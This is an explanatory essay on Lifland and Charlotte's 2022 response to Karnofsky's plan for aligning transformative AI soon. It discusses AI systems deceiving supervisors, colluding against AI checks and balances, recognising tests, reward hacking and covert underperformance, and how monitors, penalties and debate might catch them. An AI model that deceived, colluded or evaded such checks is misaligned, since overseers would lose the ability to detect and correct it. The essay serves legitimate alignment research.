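# Eli Lifland's 2022 post on how to align transformative AI if it is developed very soon

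## The scenario and Karnofsky's plan for it

In late 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland and a co-author, Charlotte, published "Discussing how to align Transformative AI if it's developed very soon" on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where much of the public argument about AI risk takes place. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Aligning such an AI means making it pursue the aims people intend for it, and the post discusses how a company might do that with only a year or two to prepare. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), published that August. Lifland and Charlotte amend Karnofsky's plan in some places and dispute it in others.

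Lifland was then a member of Samotsvety, a small forecasting group. He told Ozzie Gooen in an interview, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, that the group's routine was fairly simple, with members choosing questions each week and discussing them. The co-author appears in the post only as Charlotte, and is probably the economist Charlotte Siegmann. Charlotte's EA Forum profile mentions a fellowship in economics at the Global Priorities Institute and links to Siegmann's website. *Economics and AI Risk* (Siegmann, 2023), a research agenda from MIT, gives the same web address.

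### The nearcast

Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses the term "nearcasting" for answering a strategic question about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. A distant future is too uncertain to plan for in detail, but people can picture the nearest case, work through it, and then ask how the answer would change if events went differently. Karnofsky also did not rule out that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, which would make the nearest case the urgent one. The authors adopt the method but warn that no single story is likely to match reality and that readers will take such stories too seriously.

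In Karnofsky's scenario, the leading AI company is the fictional Magma, a name he borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year using what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks, which means training an AI on many kinds of work and rewarding whatever human judges rate highly. Magma also has between six months and two years before there is much chance of anyone else deploying transformative AI, and it can spend that time on special safety measures.

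The plan depends on a lead of between six months and two years. The authors suggest checking this assumption, because a lead in that range might be unlikely. If the companies had more than two years, they might manage to cooperate. If they chose to race, they would probably spy on one another, and the lead would shrink to less than six months.

Karnofsky uses Cotra's argument that this kind of training goes wrong by default. Human judges reward what looks good to them, and they make mistakes. Suppose an AI writes a program that tampers with its test environment so that the code seems to run better than it does. If the judges miss the trick, the AI gets a higher score, and training strengthens its habit of looking for tricks that judges miss. If they spot the trick and penalise it, the AI may learn only to avoid tricks that judges can spot. Over many tasks, this favours an AI that behaves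 well while misbehaviour would fail and moves against its supervisors once it can win. Karnofsky calls this "playing the training game", and from the outside it looks just like good behaviour. He adopts the argument as a premise of the nearcast without claiming to be confident in it. On that premise, he rates alignment as at least reasonably hard and leaves open whether it is far harder.

### What Magma is trying to do

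Magma can cause a catastrophe by acting or by holding back. Action risk is the risk that its own AI does the damage. Karnofsky thinks unrestricted internet access might be enough for this, because a misaligned AI could exploit security holes, copy itself until its numbers rivalled the human population, and recruit people to do what it could not. Inaction risk, which rules out simply stopping, is the risk that Magma declines to build transformative AI and a less careful developer builds it instead.

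So Magma needs AI that is safe enough to use and strong enough to protect the world from other people's AI. Aligned AIs could defend against misaligned ones by patching the security holes they would exploit, watching for signs of an attack, and competing with them for money and influence. This works only while Magma's safe AIs, and the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones, so Karnofsky expects defence to delay the danger repeatedly without ending it. Alignment research could achieve more, because if Magma's AIs found much better methods, Magma could use them on its next models and share them with competitors, which would lower both risks at once. AIs might also help companies and governments monitor each other without giving up trade secrets, or draft a proposal for global governance good enough to slow the race. Karnofsky also lists helping a government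 enforce AI rules by military means, which he says raises many concerns of its own.

Magma wants its AIs to have four properties. Value alignment, in Karnofsky's broad sense, means pursuing the objectives that humans would want the AI to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and how it was reasoning. Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions. Corrigibility means letting humans alter the AI or shut it down when they want to. Legibility means helping humans follow the AI's reasoning. If asked for a solar panel twice as cost-efficient as today's, an illegible AI might hand over impenetrable software and a list of steps for factory workers, and assure people that its instructions have worked before. A legible AI would teach the engineers enough to build the panel themselves.

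Value alignment would be the most useful of the four and is the hardest to train for, because people do not know what they would want if they understood far more than they do. Honesty looks easier, because a judge can at least ask whether an answer leaves an impression that matches the AI's own picture of the world. An honest AI could also warn its owners that a plan would end with them deceived or dead. But nobody knew how to compare an AI's answers with what it "knows", or how to reward honesty without equally rewarding whatever appears honest to the most sophisticated judge. Corrigibility has the same problem, since an AI that accepts shutdown only because it sees no way to escape will pass every test of corrigibility until it sees one. Karnofsky advises training for all four anyway, at least to the point where the AI seems to have them, and relying on other measures to close the gap between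 seeming to have them and having them.

### The measures

Accurate reinforcement means rewarding the AI only for behaviour that deserves it. Magma could split a hard task into pieces small enough for a human to check. It could use AI debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judges which is right, or look for ways to pass the AI's knowledge to the judges. It could also put far more effort into each judgement. For the errors that remain, Karnofsky suggests skewed reinforcement, which means penalising a bad behaviour more heavily the harder it is to detect. Perfect judging would remove the reward for deception, which is a large part of Cotra's problem, but Magma still would not know how the AI will act in situations that never came up in training.

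Magma cannot stage the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could take over. It tries to get close through adversarial training, searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and penalising the AI for it. In one illustration, Magma trains out bad behaviour in the worst 1% of cases, then in the worst 1% of those, and so on for five rounds, until it has in some sense dealt with the worst 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Karnofsky does not conclude that the risk of catastrophe would be anywhere near that low, since deployment brings opportunities that no round contained. He hopes the AI will have met so many fake opportunities that it never trusts a real one, but a clever enough AI might instead learn to tell the tests from the real world. He would worry much less if Magma had "relaxed" adversarial training, an idea from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which would simulate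 inputs that nobody can actually produce. An example is finding out how the language model GPT-3 would continue a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022.

Preventing exploits is closer to ordinary security work. Magma should patch its software, keep AIs in training off the internet where it can, and pick supervisors who are hard to manipulate or blackmail. It should ask an AI for a readable guide to developing a technology instead of having the AI develop it. These measures limit the damage a misaligned AI could do. They also improve training, because an AI that never finds a working exploit isn't rewarded for using one.

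Magma would also use testing and threat assessment to find out whether its other measures are working. It might re-examine a piece of AI-written code that its normal process had passed as safe, this time with a hundred times the usual effort. It might build a virtual world that an AI could seize, and commit to spending $10 million on running that world whatever the AI does in it, with no penalty for a takeover, in the hope that a misaligned AI will seize it and reveal its misalignment. If researchers learn to read an AI's internal state, Karnofsky thinks they may do better to save the technique for tests, since training against it could teach the AI to disguise its thoughts. When a test reveals a problem, Magma should not just penalise the behaviour and carry on, because the finding means that its methods are failing, and other developers need to know about it.

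Magma can also build limited AIs, deliberately restricting their task, autonomy, planning horizon or capability to make them safer to use. A limited AI might do one narrow job and have little information about its own situation. It might be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for an immediate result. Or it might be process-based, meaning that it is rewarded when humans approve of its reasoning or plan, and never for how the plan turns out. A process-based AI has much less incentive to tamper with the world, because the only useful target for manipulation is the person reading the plan. Karnofsky doubts that limited AIs will be powerful enough to do everything Magma needs, but they could still supervise more powerful AIs that can.

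### Why checks and balances are at the centre

AI checks and balances is Karnofsky's term for using varied AI systems to supervise and criticise one another. He makes it a central element of the plan because every other measure lacks enough capable supervisors. Humans cannot read all the code, invent all the hostile inputs or find all the security holes. AIs could, and as they improved, the effort going into alignment would grow along with the systems that needed aligning. An AI critic may also think like the AI it is watching. To catch a deception that no human would notice, it would need only the particular non-human ability that made the deception possible, rather than superhuman ability in every area.

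He sees three ways this could fail. When one AI accuses another of deceit, a human must decide which is lying, and the more persuasive AI may not be the truthful one. AIs that are meant to check one another may also collude against their supervisors. For example, a critic might notice that a plan would disempower humanity but keep quiet because the AIs in charge afterwards would reward its silence. Finally, both problems might appear only after years in which the arrangement seemed to work, once the AIs had become more capable than the people judging them.

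Karnofsky's remedy is to vary the critics. Magma can punish some for false alarms and others for missing a problem. It can make some larger than others, let only some see another model's internal state, and delete random facts from what a critic knows, so that no AI can be sure what the others will notice. Critics that almost never raise a false alarm are especially valuable, because a single warning from one is enough to act on. Karnofsky adds that these measures don't have to be foolproof, since even a small rise in the odds of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile, a claim Lifland's post disputes.

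*Response to Holden's alignment plan*, a reply from December 2022, objects that these tools are too much like the ones people have already used to build human institutions, few of which have reduced existential risk and many of which have made it worse. The comparison suits the name and fits the problem of judging between rival accusers quite well, but it fits the rest of the plan less well. Karnofsky's defences against collusion rely on powers that no government has, such as running the same official a thousand times, erasing part of an auditor's memory or looking inside a minister's head.

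### The odds

The main reason for hope is that Magma may never have to supervise an AI vastly smarter than its supervisors. It can train AIs slightly more capable than humans, make sure those are safe, use them to train slightly more capable ones, and so on. Even if capabilities jumped overnight, Magma could probably run the new algorithm on less computing power to get a model only a little stronger than the ones it already trusts. Karnofsky finds this plausible and admits that he does not know the counter-argument. He thinks many of the people most confident of failure imagine a sudden leap to an AI that sees through every test and every critic, and he agrees that none of his measures would work against such an AI.

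Each step to more capable AIs carries its own risk, though. The plan keeps AIs in check by a balance of forces, which has to hold at every step until the AIs can build successors that would be safe without it. If that takes extraordinary capabilities, there may be many steps. Some precautions are also slow, and more AI labour may not make up for the time they take. Developing a secure operating system, for example, takes longer than patching a particular hole.

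Karnofsky gave no probability of an AI takeover in this nearcast, saying only that he had little sympathy for anyone who put it below 10% or above 90%. There were few leading AI companies in 2022, and he saw a solid hope that all of them would invest heavily in safety and accept long delays, perhaps after a public accident frightened them. But he also found it easy to imagine at least one that would not. Such a company would train away each bad behaviour as it appeared and neglect security because its models did not seem dangerous yet. The first AI to escape from it could leave back doors for stronger ones to use later.

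## The authors' own plan: cooperation between companies, limited AIs and safeguards against collusion

In Karnofsky's plan, Magma aligns and deploys its AIs, then uses them to protect the world from everyone else's. The authors want Magma to also prepare to stand aside if a competitor has the better AI.

### Deploying the most aligned AI, whoever built it

Magma would test how well aligned its AI is and help other careful companies align theirs. It would also sign an agreement with the leading companies to deploy whichever AI was most aligned, so it might shelve a fairly well-aligned AI because a rival's was better aligned. It could also use its test results to persuade policymakers that AI companies need strict rules. The authors don't expect Karnofsky to object, because he has argued elsewhere that people worry too much about who builds transformative AI first and too little about the pressure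 that competition puts on everyone.

The authors argue for the agreement on the grounds that luck affects alignment. Spending more on safety should help, but a company also has to bet on a research approach, and a careful company can bet wrong. In the authors' example, firm 1 has a 10% chance of building an ambitiously aligned AI, meaning one that humanity could safely give full control of the future, and firm 2 has a 4% chance. Firm 1 finishes its alignment work and tests the result. The authors suppose that in more than half of all cases, the tests lower firm 1's estimate of the chance that its AI is aligned to below 4%, and firm 1 would then rather let firm 2 go ahead.

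The authors assume the "more than half" without deriving it, but it is coherent. Suppose the tests lower firm 1's estimate to 2% in 60% of cases and raise it to 22% in the rest. The average is still 10%, as it must be, and firm 1 steps aside more than half the time. The option to switch raises the chance of success only slightly, from 10% to 11.2%, because firm 1 switches only when neither firm is likely to succeed. An agreement between equals would be worth more. If both firms started at 10%, got test results like firm 1's and succeeded or failed independently, choosing the better AI would raise the chance to 14.8%. If they had used the same alignment method, they would tend to fail together and the agreement would add little.

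In an appendix, the authors give a toy model of the same idea. It represents alignment as a number that could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5 for firm 1, and between 0.25 and 1.25 for firm 2, which has fewer resources. The value of the future is the square of that number, so extra alignment matters more at the top of the range. A test halves firm 1's uncertainty, and the authors calculate a 30% chance that firm 1 will then expect a better future from firm 2's AI. They make a small error that barely matters, putting the point at which firm 1 is indifferent between the two AIs at 0.798 instead of 0.79.

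The way the model treats testing matters more. A bad result can leave firm 1 thinking its AI's alignment might be as low as 0.25, a value it had ruled out before the test. To always halve the range without this flaw, a test must reveal whether the AI's alignment is in the upper or lower half. Firm 1 would then switch half the time, but the expected value of the future would rise by only about 3%.

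The agreement would also take time to reach. The authors guess, very roughly, that helping other companies and negotiating terms could take 1 to 36 months in the best 0.5–10% of scenarios. Magma's lead is six months to two years, and less cautious companies might speed up in the meantime. The authors also assume that the companies would not share code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI), which would make it harder to check a rival's test results. They expect prestige to make deployment hard to resist, so they would like companies to earn more prestige for holding back a dangerous model.

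A contract among leading companies to shelve one product in favour of a rival's could break competition law, which the post doesn't discuss. Magma would probably want the government's approval before signing one.

### What kind of AI to build

Karnofsky wanted Magma's AIs to have value alignment, honesty, corrigibility and legibility. The authors add differential capability and robustness. Differential capability is skill at the particular things Magma needs, such as alignment research, since more general advances could shorten the time available or help less careful developers. Robustness means the AI keeps its other good properties in situations nobody foresaw.

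These properties can conflict. Making an AI twice as legible might not be worth making it a hundred times less capable, although the authors think companies invest so little in safety that the problem hardly arises in practice. They suggest that Magma first choose the kind of AI it wants, then work out which properties that AI needs.

They describe three possible targets. An ambitiously value-aligned AI needs robust value alignment and enough capability to hold off misaligned competitors. Honesty is useful only as a means to that end, and such an AI might even deceive its supervisors for their own good. A correctable AI can have flawed values as long as people know about the flaws and can step in. Humans or other AIs constantly check its actions and reverse some of them. A question-answering AI, or oracle, needs to be honest and legible and to aim only at answering well. Magma could treat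 the correctable AI and the oracle as steps towards the ambitiously aligned one. That seems safer than aiming for that one directly, since supervisors who catch an AI deceiving them can't easily tell whether it was for their own good.

Magma would rely heavily on limited AIs, and the authors list six ways to limit one. Magma can let an AI make plans but not carry them out, as with an oracle. It can give the AI a narrow task, as with a software tool. It can build in constraints such as "obey humans", so that the AI does not simply pursue the best result by any means. It can hold back the AI's capabilities, for example by using the previous generation of a model. It can narrow what the AI optimises for, as with a myopic AI. It can also make the AI easier to understand, for example by supervising its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These methods overlap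 and often make the AI less useful, and some may work only in combination. The authors doubt that myopia achieves much alone, but they think it could make a narrow or weak AI less likely to deceive or collude.

The authors also suggest that Magma build two tools for reading an AI's internal state, designed to work as differently as possible. Karnofsky was inclined to reserve such tools for testing, but the authors would use one in training. Magma would train the AI until tool A found nothing wrong, then check it with tool B, which had played no part in training. If tool B still found bad intentions, Magma would know the AI had learned to hide them from tool A.

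The post drew two comments on LessWrong and none on the EA Forum. In one of them, Peter S. Park, who later co-wrote a survey of AI deception, doubts that reading an AI's internal state will be much use in practice. *The limited upside of interpretability* gives the fuller argument, which is that an AI and its surroundings may form a system so complex that there is no quicker way to learn what the AI will do in an environment than to run it in that exact environment. Park expects deceptive intent to be at least as hard to read from a neural network as behaviour is from a genome. In response to critics, Park clarified that researchers will learn useful things from an AI's internals, but too slowly to solve alignment in a short time.

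The warning about tool B is fair, but the alternative doesn't look much better, since Magma cannot stage a real chance to take over. Park similarly argues that testers with human-level abilities cannot stage, for example, a world in which someone has broken RSA encryption.

### Random tests

Karnofsky wanted Magma's audits to be "intense and randomized". The authors take "intense" to mean that Magma devotes a large share of its resources to testing and examines a few situations very thoroughly instead of many lightly. They tentatively agree. They are less sure what "randomized" means. Their best guess is that Magma would give a deployed AI trick inputs at truly random times over several days or more, so that the AI could not predict when a test was coming. They are confused about whether this is feasible or even conceptually possible.

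They also mention a simple simulated organism that evolved a way around randomised tests by playing dead some of the time. The comparison with Magma is loose, because the simulation had a great many organisms and the trick could spread even if it often failed. Magma may train its AIs quite differently. But an advanced AI would probably be better than a simulated organism at beating random tests. Random timing also doesn't make a fake opportunity look real, so an AI that recognises a test from its content doesn't need to know the schedule.

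The authors would also ask forecasters with strong track records to assess the overall risk. The value of all this testing depends on what Magma is prepared to do about a bad result. The tests would matter a great deal if Magma could wait another five months, or drop its own AI and bet on the second company.

### When would AIs collude?

Karnofsky's system of AI checks and balances fails if the AIs work together against their supervisors. The authors treat this collusion as ordinary cooperation and assume that each AI acts to maximise some goal. Whether cooperation helps an AI achieve its goal then depends partly on the AIs' goals and partly on how they reason about one another.

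An AI has an indexical goal if it wants something for itself, such as legal ownership of as many paperclips as possible. Its goal is non-indexical if it wants the world to be a certain way, such as containing as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes or owns them. If Magma threatens to shut it down, an AI that wants to own paperclips gains nothing from a conspiracy that succeeds after it is gone, but an AI that wants paperclips to exist might accept shutdown if a later AI would then make more of them.

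The authors also distinguish two theories of rational choice. Suppose Magma asks two copies of an AI to audit each other's work, with no way to communicate. Each copy earns 1 point for reporting a flaw in the other's work, and 3 points if the other doesn't report the flaw in its work. Each therefore gets 1 point if both report and 3 if both stay silent. An AI that follows causal decision theory counts only what its choice can cause. It can't affect the other copy's choice, and reporting earns it an extra point either way, so it reports. An AI that follows evidential decision theory also treats its choice as evidence of what the other copy will do. Since the other copy will almost certainly choose as it does, it expects 3 points from staying silent and only 1 from reporting. Both copies therefore stay silent, which amounts to collusion.

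An evidential AI might reason this way only about AIs similar to itself, or about all AIs. The authors combine these possibilities with the two kinds of goal and tentatively list the strategies they find most promising in each case:

| | Causal decision theory | Evidential, towards similar AIs only | Evidential, towards all AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexical goals | Shutdown after each interaction, myopia, zero-sum rewards, fewer channels of communication | Shutdown, varied AIs, myopia | Shutdown, myopia, varied AIs |
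| Non-indexical goals | Varied AIs, shutdown, myopia, zero-sum rewards, fewer channels of communication | Varied AIs | Nothing promising without limiting the AIs' capabilities |

Magma would have to commit credibly to the shutdowns, because AIs that expect to meet again can reward each other for cooperating. It might also close channels between the AIs, such as direct messages and access to one another's source code. Karnofsky's main remedy was to make the AIs different from one another, which makes it harder for each AI to predict the others or see them as similar to itself.

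In the worst case, AIs have non-indexical goals and treat their own choices as evidence of what all other AIs will choose. Shutdown does not deter them, because they care about what happens in the world after they are gone. They can coordinate without exchanging messages, even if their designs differ. The authors find no promising strategy for this case that leaves the AIs' capabilities intact.

Lifland and Charlotte do not estimate how likely collusion is in any of the six cases, and they have different intuitions about which decision theory AIs would follow. They also do not know how Magma could ensure that an AI had indexical goals. For now, Magma could not tell which case applied, so it would do best to combine several of these precautions.

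The authors do not settle what happens if AIs follow rough habits instead of maximising a goal. Magma might then learn which situations lead the AIs to cooperate and keep them out of those situations, if people can understand the habits.

### Why Lifland rejects the simulation analogy

Karnofsky's test, in which Magma lets an AI seize a $10 million virtual world, also depends on whether AIs will make sacrifices for one another. A misaligned AI might behave well so that Magma will trust later AIs like it, one of which might then take over the real world. Karnofsky thinks the AI would probably seize the virtual world instead. In his analogy, humanity is about to build a utopia across the galaxy when it finds strong evidence that it lives in a simulation. The programmers meant to train humans to stay on Earth, but have promised to let the utopia run for at least millions of years. Humans could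 stay on Earth to trick the programmers into deploying a similar AI in their own universe, where it might build something even bigger. Karnofsky expects humans would build their utopia, which would warn the programmers that the training had failed.

Lifland asks what Karnofsky's analogy is supposed to prove. If Karnofsky means that taking the utopia is rational, Lifland thinks he should show it with an expected value calculation. If Karnofsky means that humans would take it even though it is irrational, Lifland sees no reason why a very advanced AI would make the same mistake.

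A rough calculation supports Lifland's view. Suppose the AI is offered $10 million of computing, a real takeover is worth $10 trillion to it, and it values every dollar equally. It then gains by holding back if doing so raises the chance of a takeover by more than one in a million. The humans in the analogy are also offered far more than the AI is, since they can have a galaxy for millions of years. The test could still catch an AI that wanted resources for itself, or one that preferred a modest certain gain to a long shot. Lifland isn't sure the disagreement matters much, because he expects this kind of failure only once AIs are extremely advanced.

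### Setting AIs against one another

The authors suggest that AIs with orthogonal, or unrelated, goals would be less willing to give up immediate rewards for one another. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, would seem to have no reason to make a sacrifice for one that wants bottles. The second LessWrong commenter replies that such AIs can easily trade, by choosing actions that help one and don't hurt the other. They could take over a factory and divide the machines. To prevent this, the commenter says, Magma would need AIs with exactly opposite goals, if anyone can build them. The commenter is right that unrelated goals leave plenty of room for a deal, even though they remove one reason to cooperate.

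The authors' zero-sum reward would not necessarily create that opposition. Magma would divide a total reward of 1 among the AI critics according to how many flaws each had found. If one critic found three flaws and another found one, they would get 0.75 and 0.25, so each could gain reward only at the other's expense. But an AI trained on this reward may come to want something else entirely, such as paperclips, and could then trade as before. Even critics that wanted only reward would have a reason to cooperate if they could seize control of the scoring, because the total stays at 1 only while Magma controls it.

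The commenter still thinks collusion might be manageable in the nearcast, and points to a 2022 post by Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler objects to the assumption that several superintelligent AIs would inevitably collude. He argues that collusion becomes fragile when there are many AIs with different training and roles, when they can exchange little information, when each makes a single decision instead of a long series, and when one defector can expose the plot. Engineers have ordinary reasons to build AI systems like this, since varied critics catch more errors. Drexler draws on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015) that he found none of the objections to combining AIs with different objectives compelling.

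Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Drexler that if twenty AIs much smarter than humans can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that humans can make them betray one another. Like the LessWrong commenter, he thought that exactly opposed goals might give an AI a reason to defect, but he said that instilling such goals would take far more control than current training allows. He accepted that developers might keep weaker AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs could protect the world from stronger ones that arrived six months later. Drexler answered that they could help design and build strong defences before the stronger AIs arrived.

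Drexler set out only to show that some arrangements can prevent collusion, and he did not show that a company in Magma's position could build one within a year. But he has a reply to the authors' worst case, arguing that AIs clever enough to infer that others like them exist would also infer that some of the AIs around them are quite different and have the job of catching them. They would then conclude that collusion was too risky. This reply works only if at least one capable AI doesn't collude and the humans believe what it tells them.

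## Where the authors disagree with Karnofsky: catching deception, judging debates and supervising reasoning

Even if a capable critic refuses to collude and tells Magma that another AI is deceiving it, Magma still has to decide whether to believe the critic, and the penalty for deception has to be large enough to deter lying. Karnofsky is more hopeful than the authors on both points. He is also more hopeful about rewarding AIs for their reasoning instead of their results, though Lifland speaks only for himself in disagreeing with him there.

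### Does a small chance of getting caught deter deception?

Karnofsky's claim that a small rise in the odds of catching deception could help a lot makes most sense alongside skewed reinforcement, where heavy penalties make up for rare detection. Ticket inspectors rely on the same logic. If they check one passenger in twenty, a fine of more than twenty times the fare makes fare-dodging cost more, on average, than buying a ticket. But if they sometimes fine people who have valid tickets, a large enough fine will also deter honest passengers from riding.

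The authors' main objection concerns those honest passengers. They add that supervisors must know which deceptions are hard to catch to set the penalties, and that the AI may need to care about reward for the penalties to work.

They compare what an AI can expect from a bad action and from a good one. Let p be the chance that supervisors catch a bad action, and f the chance that they mistake a good action for a bad one. Let N be the penalty, R the reward for honest work, and B the reward for undetected deception. The authors' two formulas then become:

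Expected value of a bad action = (1 − p) × B − p × N

Expected value of a good action = (1 − f) × R − f × N

The authors assume that the AI would deceive if nobody could catch it, so B is larger than R. In their example, supervisors think they catch a certain kind of deception 50% of the time, and they double the penalty to compensate. They actually catch it 5% of the time, and the AI knows this, so it keeps deceiving them. If B is twice R, for instance, a penalty of 2R would make deception worth nothing if supervisors caught it half the time. At 5%, deception is worth 1.8R, while honest work is worth at most R.

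Magma could raise the penalty further, but at some point the AI would do best by doing nothing. The authors describe this trade-off in words, and a little algebra shows where the limit lies. Honest work beats doing nothing only if N is below R(1 − f)/f. Deception is worse than doing nothing only if N is above B(1 − p)/p. A penalty can satisfy both conditions only if

f/(1 − f) < (R/B) × p/(1 − p)

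The limit is the same if Magma requires only that deception earn less reward than honest work. If B is twice R and supervisors detect 5% of deception, they must wrongly punish less than about 2.6% of honest work. If they detect 50%, the limit rises to 33%.

So a low detection rate can be enough. If supervisors catch 5% of deceptions and wrongly punish 1% of honest work, any penalty between about 23R and 99R will work. Karnofsky's point about small increases in detection also holds. With a penalty of 23R, deception is worth 1.75R if supervisors catch 1% of it and only 0.75R if they catch 5%. But if they wrongly punish 5% of honest work as well, no penalty works, because it falls on honest and dishonest AIs equally often. Detection rates this low therefore require the critics Karnofsky describes, which almost never raise a false alarm. However, a critic cautious enough to avoid false alarms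 will probably miss more deception too.

People who monitor real AI systems face this trade-off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating people had already identified. Such an estimate covers only the kinds of cheating people can find, and this way a supervisor might believe the figure is 50% when it is 5%. AISI therefore treats its count of cheating attempts as a lower bound. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed one of its models quietly doing worse work.

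The arithmetic also holds only if the AI weighs rewards against penalties. Training would still change the habits of an AI that cared about something else, but that AI wouldn't factor the penalty into its decisions.

Magma could measure p and f by planting several kinds of deception among honest work without telling the supervisors. It could then train an AI with skewed penalties and see whether the AI gave up deception or switched to the kinds that supervisors rarely catch. Magma would still have to guess the detection rate for deceptions that nobody has thought of.

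### Can people judge debates between AIs?

Karnofsky lists hard-to-judge debates among the ways that checks and balances could fail, but the authors think the problem is harder to overcome than he does. His fallbacks include using objective tests for the few disputes that have them, such as whether a particular input makes an AI misbehave. Magma could also be more cautious when many unreliable critics raise warnings, even if it can't tell which are right. And if humans are overwhelmed by disputes they cannot judge, that is at least good evidence of a serious problem.

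Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 and made the theoretical case for it using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve. A judge with limited time who checks one AI's proof can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. If two AIs with unlimited computing power argue against each other perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

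The judge can do this because the debaters narrow the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which relies on a software library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use, and a human can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

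The proof assumes that the human always gets this last small question right. The 2018 paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic. The authors go further and say the assumption is so far from true that the theory is a poor guide to whether debate will work. They point out that human debates don't reliably favour the truth.

The authors argue that even if juries usually reach the right verdict, judges of AI debates may not, because people in court are less deceptive and more afraid of risk than an AI that maximises a goal. They also aren't sure that courts where two sides argue against each other do better than the inquisitorial courts of civil-law countries, where a judge investigates the facts. They accept that debate may suit some important questions, such as whether an AI's internal state shows an intent to kill people later, but they would not rely on it alone.

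The experiments available in 2022 did not reassure the authors. One method of judging arguments a step at a time was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. In another study, one-round debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. A third study found that AI-written critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries. Its researchers presented this as good news, but the authors reply, reasonably, that people who notice more flaws are not necessarily better at telling a good summary from a bad one.

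They also cite the problem of obfuscated arguments, which came up in experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many difficult claims, at least one of them false. The honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't find it, and so can only tell the judge that something is wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's team designed their protocol to solve this. One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities across the claims, and the prover cannot show that any one of those probabilities is wrong.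 The estimator needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. A prover can reliably win only with a "stable" argument, meaning one whose conclusion holds when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, but the team had corrected this by July 2026. The result addresses obfuscation well but doesn't resolve the authors' other objection, since the proof still assumes that human judgement is reliable on small questions.

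Experiments since 2022 are more encouraging than the ones the authors had, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the gain in Khan's study may have come from debaters quoting useful passages. Magma's judges would have a different problem, because they could see the plan but might not understand it.

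Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested something closer to that situation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because judges approved fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge often summarised the critic's objections without checking them. With only five pairings, this explanation for the difference is still a hypothesis. Nearly all the benefit came from a single good critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

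Human judges also improved in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific topic, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of it. After reading a debate, judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, they went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Weighted votes across several judges did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The gains from debate are real, but random guessing would score 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed, with one model improving from 84.9% to 90.4% and another apparently getting worse.

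Neither experiment trained the debaters to win. A debater that learns to win may learn to manipulate the judge, and people are easy to sway. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the trick, whether or not it was accusing the right person. Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical bad rhetoric might have less effect. Only one side used a trick in any debate, and the effects might partly cancel if both sides did. Even so, training debaters to win these verdicts would reward rhetoric as well as truth.

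In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train the debaters. One AI solved mathematics problems and another criticised the solutions, while a weaker AI acted as judge. Without the critic, the first AI learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high as training continued. But the critic had to keep to a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think debate training probably ends with the debaters exploiting the judge unless somebody restricts them. They could detect this exploitation because they had the correct answers to the problems, which Magma often would not have.

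Even a judge who reaches the correct verdict can be manipulated. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in a theoretical model that a debater can win honestly and still choose its arguments to influence what the judge learns about other matters.

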